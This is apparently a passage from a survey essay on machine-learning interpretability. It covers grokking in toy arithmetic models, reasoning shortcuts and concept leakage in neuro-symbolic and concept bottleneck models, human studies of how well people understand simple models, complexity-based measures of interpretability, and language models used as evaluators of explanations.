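These are all toy results. In language models, repeating a small part of the training text many times can worsen predictions on new text and damage components that copy patterns from earlier in a passage. This suggests that memorisation can displace general methods in larger networks too, but it doesn't show that a language model trained on less text would consist of stored examples.

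### Addition around a clock

In a second set of toy experiments from the same period, a model learned a general method that people could read in full. The task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Much later in training, it got nearly all the unseen sums right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

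The researchers found that the trained network does this by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. On a clock, for example, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 hours is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network uses several such circles at once and combines them with standard trigonometric identities.

A network trained on too small a share of the sums memorises them and never learns the general method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Training usually penalises large weights. Memorising needs more weight for each extra sum, while the general method needs the same amount however many sums there are. If each memorised sum needed one unit of weight and the general method needed 2,000, the penalty would favour the general method only above 2,000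 sums. They confirmed a surprising prediction of this account, that a network that has learned the general method will go back to memorising if it is trained further on a set below the threshold.

This threshold does not apply directly to language models, because nobody can measure what share of possible sentences a model was trained on. Even in arithmetic, the threshold depends on the network and the weight penalty.

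A theoretical result gives a more general reason why the amount of data might matter. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how Bayesian learning chooses between two solutions inside one network. It approximately favours the solution with the lower value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The simple solution wins until there are about 43,000 examples.

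Less data can therefore favour a simpler solution, but λ doesn't measure how easy a solution is for a person to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry that a network will settle on a simple solution its designers didn't intend. Ordinary training doesn't follow the Bayesian formula exactly, so the calculation indicates only what could happen.

### Are larger models easier to read?

If general features replace stored examples as data grow, large models trained on large datasets might be easier to understand than medium-sized ones. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on networks' internal workings, proposed a version of this idea, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts properly. Still stronger models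 can represent clear concepts that people recognise. Once models exceed human ability, their concepts may become unfamiliar, making the models harder to understand again.

Kreiman and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the middle part of this curve. They invented three kinds of artificial molecular energy, in which the interaction between two atoms weakens in proportion to 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, where r is the distance between them. They trained transformers on the total energy and measured how quickly attention between atoms weakened with distance. Attention scores determine how strongly information about one atom affects the network's representation of another. In small models trained on little data, attention weakened faster when the interaction did, but the exponents for attention were far from the true ones. They moved closer as the researchers increased model size and data.

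The experiment used artificial energies and about a thousandth of the full molecular dataset. It increased model size and data together, and the researchers knew which law to look for. In their transformer trained on real molecular energies, some attention patterns followed familiar physics, but others were hard to anticipate, and a few grew stronger with distance. An attention score covers only one step of the calculation.

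Results from other networks offer some support. In small experiments on memorisation, larger networks needed less data to reach the general solution, although they could also memorise more. Size also helped in Gao and colleagues' sparse models and Guide Labs' concept models, though more training text did not always help. But both groups trained their networks specifically to be readable, so their results may not apply to ordinary networks.

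Whether a larger network is easier to read depends largely on what "easier" means. It might well have clearer concepts, but it has more calculations to work through, so it is harder to read by Lipton's standard of simulatability. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training ordinary networks of several sizes on the same data, analysing them all with the same method, and measuring how well the resulting explanations predict each network's behaviour on new inputs. They would also need to vary the amount of data separately, because the toy experiments suggest that a large network trained on too little data may just memorise it.

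## Do a model's named parts mean what their names say?

People rely on the names of a structured model's parts to follow it. For example, NS-CL's program for counting red objects is readable only if the variable called "red" responds to red objects. NS-CL learned that concept without labelled objects, which saves many labels but can also make the program harder to understand. If people supply the rules and label only the answers, several meanings of the concepts may fit those answers equally well, and training does not favour the meanings that match the names.

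In an extreme example from Marra and colleagues, a network is given images of three handwritten digits and must classify them so that the first two add up to the third, without being given the sum. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by classifying every digit as 0.

CLEVR's questions leave much less room for a named part to mean something other than its name. A system that swapped red and blue would miscount the red objects in any picture with different numbers of red and blue objects.

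### Counting the readings that fit

Let g stand for the true concepts in an input, α for the map from those concepts to the ones the model reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define α as a *reasoning shortcut* if the model is able to learn it, it misreports at least one combination of concepts, and

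β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

In other words, the model reports the wrong concepts but the rule still produces the right label.

Suppose a picture shows two handwritten symbols, each a 0 or a 1. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they match. A single recogniser reads the symbols one at a time, so there are only four deterministic maps from true symbol to predicted symbol. The table shows the labels each map produces for the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, first under exclusive-or and then under "and", which gives 1 only if both symbols are 1.

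| What the recogniser does | Exclusive-or | "And" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both symbols correctly | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Swaps 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reads everything as 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reads everything as 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

With exclusive-or, a recogniser that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every final label right, just as a correct one does. If someone labels a single symbol as a 1, the swapped reading no longer fits. With "and", only the correct reading fits, so the recogniser can learn both symbols from the final labels alone.

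More pictures would not help with exclusive-or, because the table already covers every pair and both readings would score 100% on a million more examples. The usual definition of sample complexity concerns the accuracy of the predicted labels, so a method can have enough examples by that definition and still be unable to determine which symbol is which.

The number of shortcuts depends heavily on whether one recogniser reads each symbol separately. A network that reads the whole picture at once can report any pair for each of the four true pairs, which allows 256 maps. Sixteen of them fit the exclusive-or labels, so there are 15 shortcuts instead of one. For "and", 27 maps fit, because the network can mix up the three pairs labelled 0 in any way. So "and" is less ambiguous than exclusive-or only if a shared recogniser reads each symbol separately.

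Marconato and colleagues also describe a general test for shared recognisers. The test uses only inputs whose symbols are all the same. If the rule gives a different label for each symbol, as addition does (0 + 0 is 0 and 1 + 1 is 2), then reducing the label error to zero also reduces the concept error to zero. Exclusive-or fails the test because 00 and 11 both give 0. Even when a rule passes, the concepts may improve slowly. With k symbols, the upper limit on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the label error, so for two symbols a hundredfold fall in label error lowers that limit only tenfold.

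### Pedestrians read as red lights

The survey's main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network could report every pedestrian as a red light, and the car would still stop whenever it should. But when it stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation it gave would be easy to understand but false.

The number of possible confusions grows quickly. Suppose a car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. These three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, and seven of them mean "stop". A network that processes the whole scene at once could output any of those seven in place of any other and still predict the right action. So 7^7, or 823,543, deterministic maps fit every label, but only one identifies every combination correctly.

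Marconato and colleagues point out that this does no harm if people want only correct decisions under the same rules. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the concepts under different rules. For example, an ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If it uses the faulty network, it will drive on when people are in the road. Formal verification can fail in a similar way. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the car may still not stop if the variable stays false when a person steps out.

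### Symmetries in the rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of swapping concepts that leave every rule satisfied. In its opening example, a network has to match four symbols, here called A, B, C and D, to the digits 0 to 3. The rules are that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3, and the intended answer is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. But eight assignments satisfy the rules, because either pair of symbols can take 0 and 3 while the other takes 1 and 2, and the digits within each pair can be swapped.

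If someone labels B as 1, C must be 2, but A and D can still be 0 and 3 in either order. (Takemura and colleagues say that this label leaves four assignments. That would be correct if two symbols could share a digit, but they assume that all four digits differ, which leaves two.) A second label on A or D determines the remaining digits, but one on C adds no information because the rules already imply it. No rule connects the pair A and D with the pair B and C, so each pair needs its own label.

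There are symmetries other than swaps. For example, a network might learn three symbols for the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock, using only the rule that each symbol comes one hour after the one before. Exchanging two of the hours breaks this rule, but moving all three forward by an hour does not. Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out swaps is necessary for avoiding shortcuts, but show with a similar example that it isn't sufficient.

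They also provide a program that searches for alternative assignments before deployment, and a procedure that adds rules until only the intended assignment remains. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Labelling every ambiguous symbol is always enough to identify the intended assignment, but the number of labels needed can be much smaller. If each label halves the number of assignments that still fit, ten labels are enough to choose among a thousand.

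### One labelled example per concept

A label that rules out a shortcut in principle still has to influence training. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested a way to make better use of very few concept labels. In their MNIST-EvenOdd test, a model sees pairs of handwritten digits, each pair labelled with its sum. The training set has 6,720 examples but covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, none of which mixes odd and even digits. The sums for the even digits are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A model can get all of these right by reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7.

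Andolfi and Giunchiglia added *prototypes* to several neuro-symbolic systems. A network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The prototype for "4" is the point for the labelled image of a 4, or the average if there are several such images. For a new image at point z, the probability of a concept c depends on its distance from each prototype:

p(c) = exp(−‖z − prototype of c‖²) / the sum of the same expression over all the concepts

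If the squared distance to the prototype is 1 for "4", 3 for "5" and much larger for the rest, the probabilities are about 88% for "4" and 12% for "5".

Training on the sums then moves each point towards prototypes that would make the sum correct, and more strongly towards those whose concepts are already more probable. An image that resembles the labelled 4 will therefore tend to be classified as a 4, even if reading it as a 5 would also satisfy the rules. In an ordinary network, images without concept labels influence training only through the rules, and thousands of them can outweigh ten labelled ones.

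One example compares the sizes of these training signals for an image of a dog. The rules connect animals with their classes, such as dogs with mammals. With prototypes, the signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". An ordinary network would have a signal of about 1.0 for each.

The results below are for DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most instances of a concept and is usually right when it reports one. In Kand-Logic, the model must decide whether three pictures of coloured shapes share a pattern.

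| Concept labels | Concept F1, MNIST-EvenOdd | Concept F1, Kand-Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 25% |
| One example of each, plus altered copies, used for pretraining | 55% | 91% |
| One example of each, with prototypes | 96% | 94% |

On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement came from the labels, and the prototypes added little, probably because red triangles all look much alike. The prototypes made a large difference on handwriting, which varies more. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one Kand-Logic class without a labelled example, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell to 65%, and when they left two, it fell to 42%.

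The method worked much less well on BDD-OIA, a real driving dataset of about 22,500 frames from car cameras. The frames are labelled with four actions and with 21 concepts that might explain them, such as a red light or a pedestrian. With concept labels on 126 images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 8% to 16%, but the spread between runs was about 15 points, so the gain is uncertain. A measure of how far the model merges different concepts improved more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, but with an F1 of 16%, the concepts' names are still unreliable.

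This failure is partly due to the data. Many of the concepts are rare, and some frames make sense only in light of earlier ones. Even the human labels can be misleading. The "pedestrian" label applies only if a pedestrian caused the car to stop, so a frame with people crossing in front of a car at a red light may lack it. The method's theory also assumes that all images of one concept lie closest to a single prototype, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for street scenes.

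### Concepts that carry too much

A *concept bottleneck model* has one part that predicts concepts from the input and another that predicts the answer from those concepts. It learns from labels for both the concepts and the answers, often on every training example. If a user corrects a wrong concept, the answer should improve. With this many labels, the model is unlikely to swap two concepts completely. A concept with the right meaning can still carry extra information, which is called leakage.

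*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. Suppose it reports a high grade with a value of 0.97 for patients whose cancer has spread and 0.91 for the others. A doctor would read both values as "high grade", but the part of the model that chooses the treatment can use the difference between them. A doctor who replaced either value with 1 would unknowingly erase that difference.

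Their main measure of leakage uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let c be the true value of a concept, ĉ the model's value for it, y the answer and H(y) the uncertainty about the answer in bits. Then

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

For example, suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of one concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty. If the model's value for that concept fully determines the answer, it removes 100%, so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

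A model can be perfectly accurate and still have this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and 100% on the answers. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should make no difference to a model that already has them right. One model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts from the start. The other, which had been trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept labels, was 67 percentage points less accurate because it had been relying on small differences in the concepts' values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the loss of accuracy from such replacements ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

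Giving the concept labels more weight reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and too much weight prevents the model from learning the task properly. Leakage disappears if designers train the two parts separately and pass on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, because a single bit can't encode small differences.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

The word "bottleneck" suggests that only the concepts get through. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard training method doesn't impose this limit. The method requires each concept to be recoverable from its own part of the model's internal representation, but it doesn't stop that part from holding other information. In the worst case, that part could encode the entire input.

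Their remedy is to penalise anything in the representation that the concept does not predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. A model that used 3.2 for patients whose cancer has spread and 2.8 for the others would be penalised for that difference.

The table shows results on MPI3D, an image dataset, for the task of naming an object's shape. The object's horizontal position was relevant to the task but was not one of the concepts. The middle column shows what share of the uncertainty about that position the representation removes, beyond what the concepts explain.

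| Model | Information about position | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| With a weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| With a medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The concepts were nearly useless for this task, and most of the standard model's accuracy came from leakage. But all the concept models predicted the concepts perfectly, so a user might well have assumed that the concepts explained the model's accurate answers. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with more informative concepts, the strong penalty lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

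### Can leakage be useful?

Few people would want the model with 24.9% accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can think of every relevant concept in advance. A model without the concept "scales", for instance, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the answer some other way. Banning such leakage makes the model inaccurate, and people are likely to use an opaque model instead.

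Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts. To achieve this, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to give good answers both in normal use and when every concept has its true value. This addresses the failure that Parisini and colleagues found, in which supplying the true values made the answers much worse. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include misleading correlations that fail in new conditions, but regards this as a general weakness of neural networks.

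Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This part of the defence is weaker. The listed concepts can't explain the correct answer, but the model's predictions follow entirely from them, even if those predictions are often wrong.

The two sides seem to want different things from a readable model. Benign leakage preserves a user's ability to correct the model, but it gives up what Lipton called decomposability, since "tumour grade" no longer has a meaning of its own. A doctor who wants to know why the model recommended a treatment needs that meaning. One compromise is to put the extra information in a separate part with no concept name, much like the remainder in Steerling-8B, which Almudévar and colleagues suggest for future work. The named concepts could then keep their meanings, and users would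 know that something else also affects the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such side channels as leakage too, so the disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means.

### Where labels help most

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried labelling every 4 and every 9 in the MNIST-EvenOdd training set, which comes to 3,360 digits if the 16 pairs are equally common. Concept F1 was 1%, 12% and 22% in the three systems they tested, even though a model that reads 4 correctly could in principle learn to read 6 from 4 + 6 = 10. Two of the systems reached 96% or more when the researchers also penalised them for using too few of the digits. With prototypes and one labelled image of each of the ten digits, all three reached at least 95%.

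A few well-placed labels can matter more for readability than many labels on the output, and extra output labels can even make the concepts worse. On the driving data, Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave an ordinary version of DeepProbLog the same few concept labels as the version with prototypes, then added more and more frames labelled only with the correct action. The ordinary version's concept F1 fell sharply, while that of the version with prototypes stayed steady.

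## Do people understand simpler models better?

Even if every part of a model is accurately named, people may still struggle to use it. In the driving study, users who had read a summary of their policy's strategy showed no sign that they could predict how well it would drive on a new track. That study was small, but other researchers have tested more directly whether people understand simple models better.

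### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and half saw only its predictions. The researchers made the two models give the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

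In the first experiment, participants looked at an apartment, guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. The table shows average differences for ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | Guess vs model's prediction | Own estimate vs model's prediction | Own estimate vs true price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
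| Two facts, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

People were much better at predicting the output of the small model whose workings they could see. But those who saw eight coefficients did worst, so showing a model's workings helped only when it had few coefficients.

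People with the small, visible model were better at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the large, hidden one. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one, who were off by $331,000 on average, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model overpriced it because of the bathrooms. People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to notice such mistakes more often. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

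This did not happen in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before seeing the model. The experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. For example, someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way. Again, the small, visible model had no more influence than the large, hidden one.

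The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. People who were good at guessing the model's inflated price may also have stuck to that guess. In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step and warned half the participants when an apartment was unusual. Without a warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With a warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

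The problem therefore seems to be where people direct their attention, which a simple warning can change. The coefficients contained the information needed to find the fault, and the researchers used them to design apartments that the model would overprice. A readable model may still help an auditor who has time to study it, even if it doesn't help a hurried user. The participants were members of the public in short sessions, so the experiments don't show how well a trained auditor would do.

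### Named concepts can slow readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity make rules hard to follow. They used decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules. The rules described the medicines or meals that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would make a correct recommendation wrong or a wrong one correct.

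Some rule sets contained intermediate concepts. For example, if several rules apply when an alien is "hoarse and anxious, or dizzy", the designer can write out that condition each time or define it once as "unsettled" and use that name in the rules. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 second |
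| One more item in each rule's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

Adding one concept to the rules slowed people down as much as adding five or six lines. More surprisingly, people were faster when the rules spelled out each concept than when the rules gave it a name. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

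This is a difficulty for structured models, which add named intermediate variables. The lunar lander policy computes a "target heading" before it chooses an engine, so a reader has to learn how that heading is computed before working out what the lander will do. Based on these figures, a new name saves the reader time only if it replaces several lines of rules.

However, the names in the experiment were new to everyone, whereas most drivers already know roughly what "target speed" means. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether names help when they are familiar or when the rules use them more often. They also mention earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Names also have uses besides calculation, since the user who told the racing car to accelerate below a certain border value needed a word for that variable.

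Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, nearly all for failing practice questions. The remaining 367 were probably better than average at following logical rules, so a typical user might find the same rule sets harder.

### Readable models against black boxes

People may also fail to use a readable model as its designers intended. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared a decision tree and a linear model with a random forest. They asked 168 people working in education about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 in real estate about models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Everyone saw which inputs mattered most to the model overall. People with a readable model also saw the tree diagram or the linear formula, while some of those with the forest also saw Shapley values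 and others saw nothing more.

Each person used one readable model and one forest. They predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the model's most important input. On average, people did no better with the readable models on either task. In the education study, they were best at predicting the output of the forest that came with no further explanation. In both studies, people rated the readable models as more confusing.

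Anyone who traced the right path through the tree would have predicted its output correctly, so people had all the information they needed. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed them, as eight visible coefficients seem to have done in the apartment-price study. When asked for the tree's most important input, many people chose the one at the top of the diagram even when another mattered more.

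These results are weaker evidence against readable models than they first appear. Each person answered only one question per task for each model, and failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Bell and colleagues also admit that their question about the most important input confused some people, because it showed a single case but asked about the model as a whole.

A larger experiment suggests that no single form of explanation is always easiest. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people explanations of a neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms. Each explanation was a list of linear weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. These were post hoc approximations of the network, but people had to read them as they would read a linear model or a tree.

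Over 27,600 trials, weights helped most with the wines, where the relationships were close to linear, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where they were not. People used trees reasonably well while looking at them but did significantly worse from memory. With weights, there was no such drop. People also found it harder to change one fact to reverse the network's answer than to predict the answer. Lage and colleagues' participants had similar trouble with questions about changed facts.

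Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked 24 students to think aloud. Some looked for the facts with the most influence instead of working through every weight. An analysis of the main experiment found that this shortcut worked better than rough mental arithmetic when the numbers were large. A model can therefore meet Lipton's standard of simulatability in principle even though its users don't simulate it.

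The wine and mushroom results also suggest that when someone knows in advance that a relationship is roughly linear, choosing weights rather than a tree may make the model easier to use as well as quicker to train.

### Preferring a model and understanding it

People tend to like simpler models. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) simplified an equation that used 42 facts to predict loan defaults into a rule with seven. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified versions of such models more readable, although the two groups preferred different versions. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared pairs of solutions to packing-style puzzles and tended to choose the simpler one, but the measured differences in complexity explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices.

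Neither result shows that people understood the simpler option better. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the small, visible model than in the large, hidden one, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

People can predict a model's decisions correctly without understanding how it makes them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated AI that classified wavy lines by the peaks and troughs in one region. Some participants predicted its decisions accurately but described its rule incorrectly. They might have noticed a different pattern that usually appeared alongside the one the AI used, in which case their predictions would fail when the two patterns did not appear together.

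### When a network is easier to read than a tree

These experiments mostly used small models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that any type of model can grow too large for a person to work through in a reasonable time. People may disagree about how long is reasonable, but the limits of human ability leave only so much room for disagreement. This is why Lipton says a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

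For example, suppose an alarm sounds when an odd number of ten switches are on. A decision tree must check all ten switches on every path, because flipping any one of them changes the answer, so it needs 1,024 leaves. A neural network can do this with ten hidden units, each of which outputs 1 or 0. The first outputs 1 if at least one switch is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The network then adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With three switches on, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the alarm sounds, while a fourth switch brings the result to 0 and the alarm stays off.

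A person could take in the whole network in a minute or two but would need far longer to check the tree. Using the tree for a single case is still easy, since it takes ten questions. Training would rarely produce a network this tidy, so the example shows only that the usual ranking can be wrong.

A *decision diagram* avoids the tree's problem by letting branches rejoin. After each switch, the diagram only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even, so 19 questions are enough.

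### Measuring readability by computation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a formal way to compare types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. Under this definition, one type is more interpretable than another for a given question if the problem of answering it is in an easier complexity class.

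Consider a lender that gives 5 points for owning a home, 3 for a steady job and 2 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 5. Three questions about this model are:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? An applicant with no points needs only one change, owning a home.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? For someone with all three, owning a home is enough.
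- How many possible applicants with certain facts would be approved? Of the four combinations that include savings, three reach 5 points.

The table shows how hard each question is to answer when every input is a yes-or-no fact. "Fast" means the time needed grows as a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method is fast in every case. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

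| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of approved combinations | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

All three questions are easier to answer for decision diagrams than for neural networks. Two are also easier for linear classifiers than for neural networks, but the third, counting, is in the same complexity class for both. Neither decision diagrams nor linear classifiers are easier overall, because each is easier for one of the questions.

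The difficulty with sufficient facts applies even to ordinary decision trees. Suppose a tree first checks whether an applicant is over 40 and then, on both branches, approves anyone who owns a home. The path for an approved applicant includes age, but owning a home is the whole reason for the approval. The path is easy to read, but finding the shortest reason can be very hard in a large tree. Bell and colleagues' participants made a related mistake about trees when they assumed that the top question was the most important. In a linear classifier, by contrast, a computer can find the shortest reason by ranking the facts by how strongly they support the decision and taking them from the top until the rest can't change it.

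Counting is hard for linear classifiers because many combinations of weights may come close to the cut-off. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. But Barceló and colleagues also prove that counting is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, since a computer can keep a running count of how many combinations reach each total. The scorecards that Rudin recommends have such weights. Even with other weights, a computer can quickly and closely approximate the count for a linear classifier, but probably not for a neural network.

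They also found that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under some standard but unproved assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) added the question of how many facts could change without changing the decision. This question gives the usual ranking, since it is fast to answer for decision diagrams and linear classifiers but NP-complete for neural networks.

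The advantage of simple models can disappear if explanations have to be realistic. An answer such as "you would get the loan if you were 20 and had 30 years' work experience" is useless. One remedy is to use a neural network to filter out implausible inputs, but *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that finding explanations then becomes about as hard for a simple model as for a neural network.

The measure fits the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, but Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it captures what people find readable. It concerns the worst case for a whole type of model and allows more time for bigger models. With 40 switches, the alarm tree would have more than a trillion leaves, so even a method that is fast relative to the tree's size would be of little use. A computer may also instantly answer a question about a 42-fact equation that a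 person couldn't work out at all.

### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model read the explanation instead. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests to score models such as linear regression and TabPFN. The language model has to predict a model's output and do other tasks, such as identifying which input matters most or finding an input that would produce a given output. The scores stayed similar when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with other language models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85.

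The tests were designed to find models that AI agents can use, and they seem to do that. Four agents produced data analyses that were 8% to 73% better when they had access to the redesigned models. But agreement between language models doesn't show that people would agree with them.

The scores could overstate or understate how well people would understand these models. A language model may easily process a long table of coefficients that would overwhelm a person. But people usually read an additive model as a set of graphed curves, and a language model given those curves as columns of numbers may do worse than a person would with the graphs. The explainable boosting machine passed only 49% of the tests, perhaps partly because of how its curves were printed.

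*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that a language model can also give the right answer without using the explanation. If the task is to predict how a classifier will label a film review, for instance, the language model can judge the review directly. Singh and colleagues reduce this risk by using invented data with unnamed inputs, so a reader can't score highly without the description.

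*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains one network to imitate a model with the help of explanations and another without them, then measures how much better the first one does. If the scores are 80% and 74%, the explanations raised the score by six percentage points. This excludes what the network could have learned without explanations, but it still measures what helps a network, not what helps a person.

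Tests like these can show whether a description contains enough information to predict a model, which is useful to know before paying for a human study. To find out whether the tests can replace a human study, researchers would have to give people and language models the same descriptions and questions and compare the results. The apartment models would be a good place to start, because the people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model, while a language model should have little trouble multiplying each coefficient by its input and adding the results.
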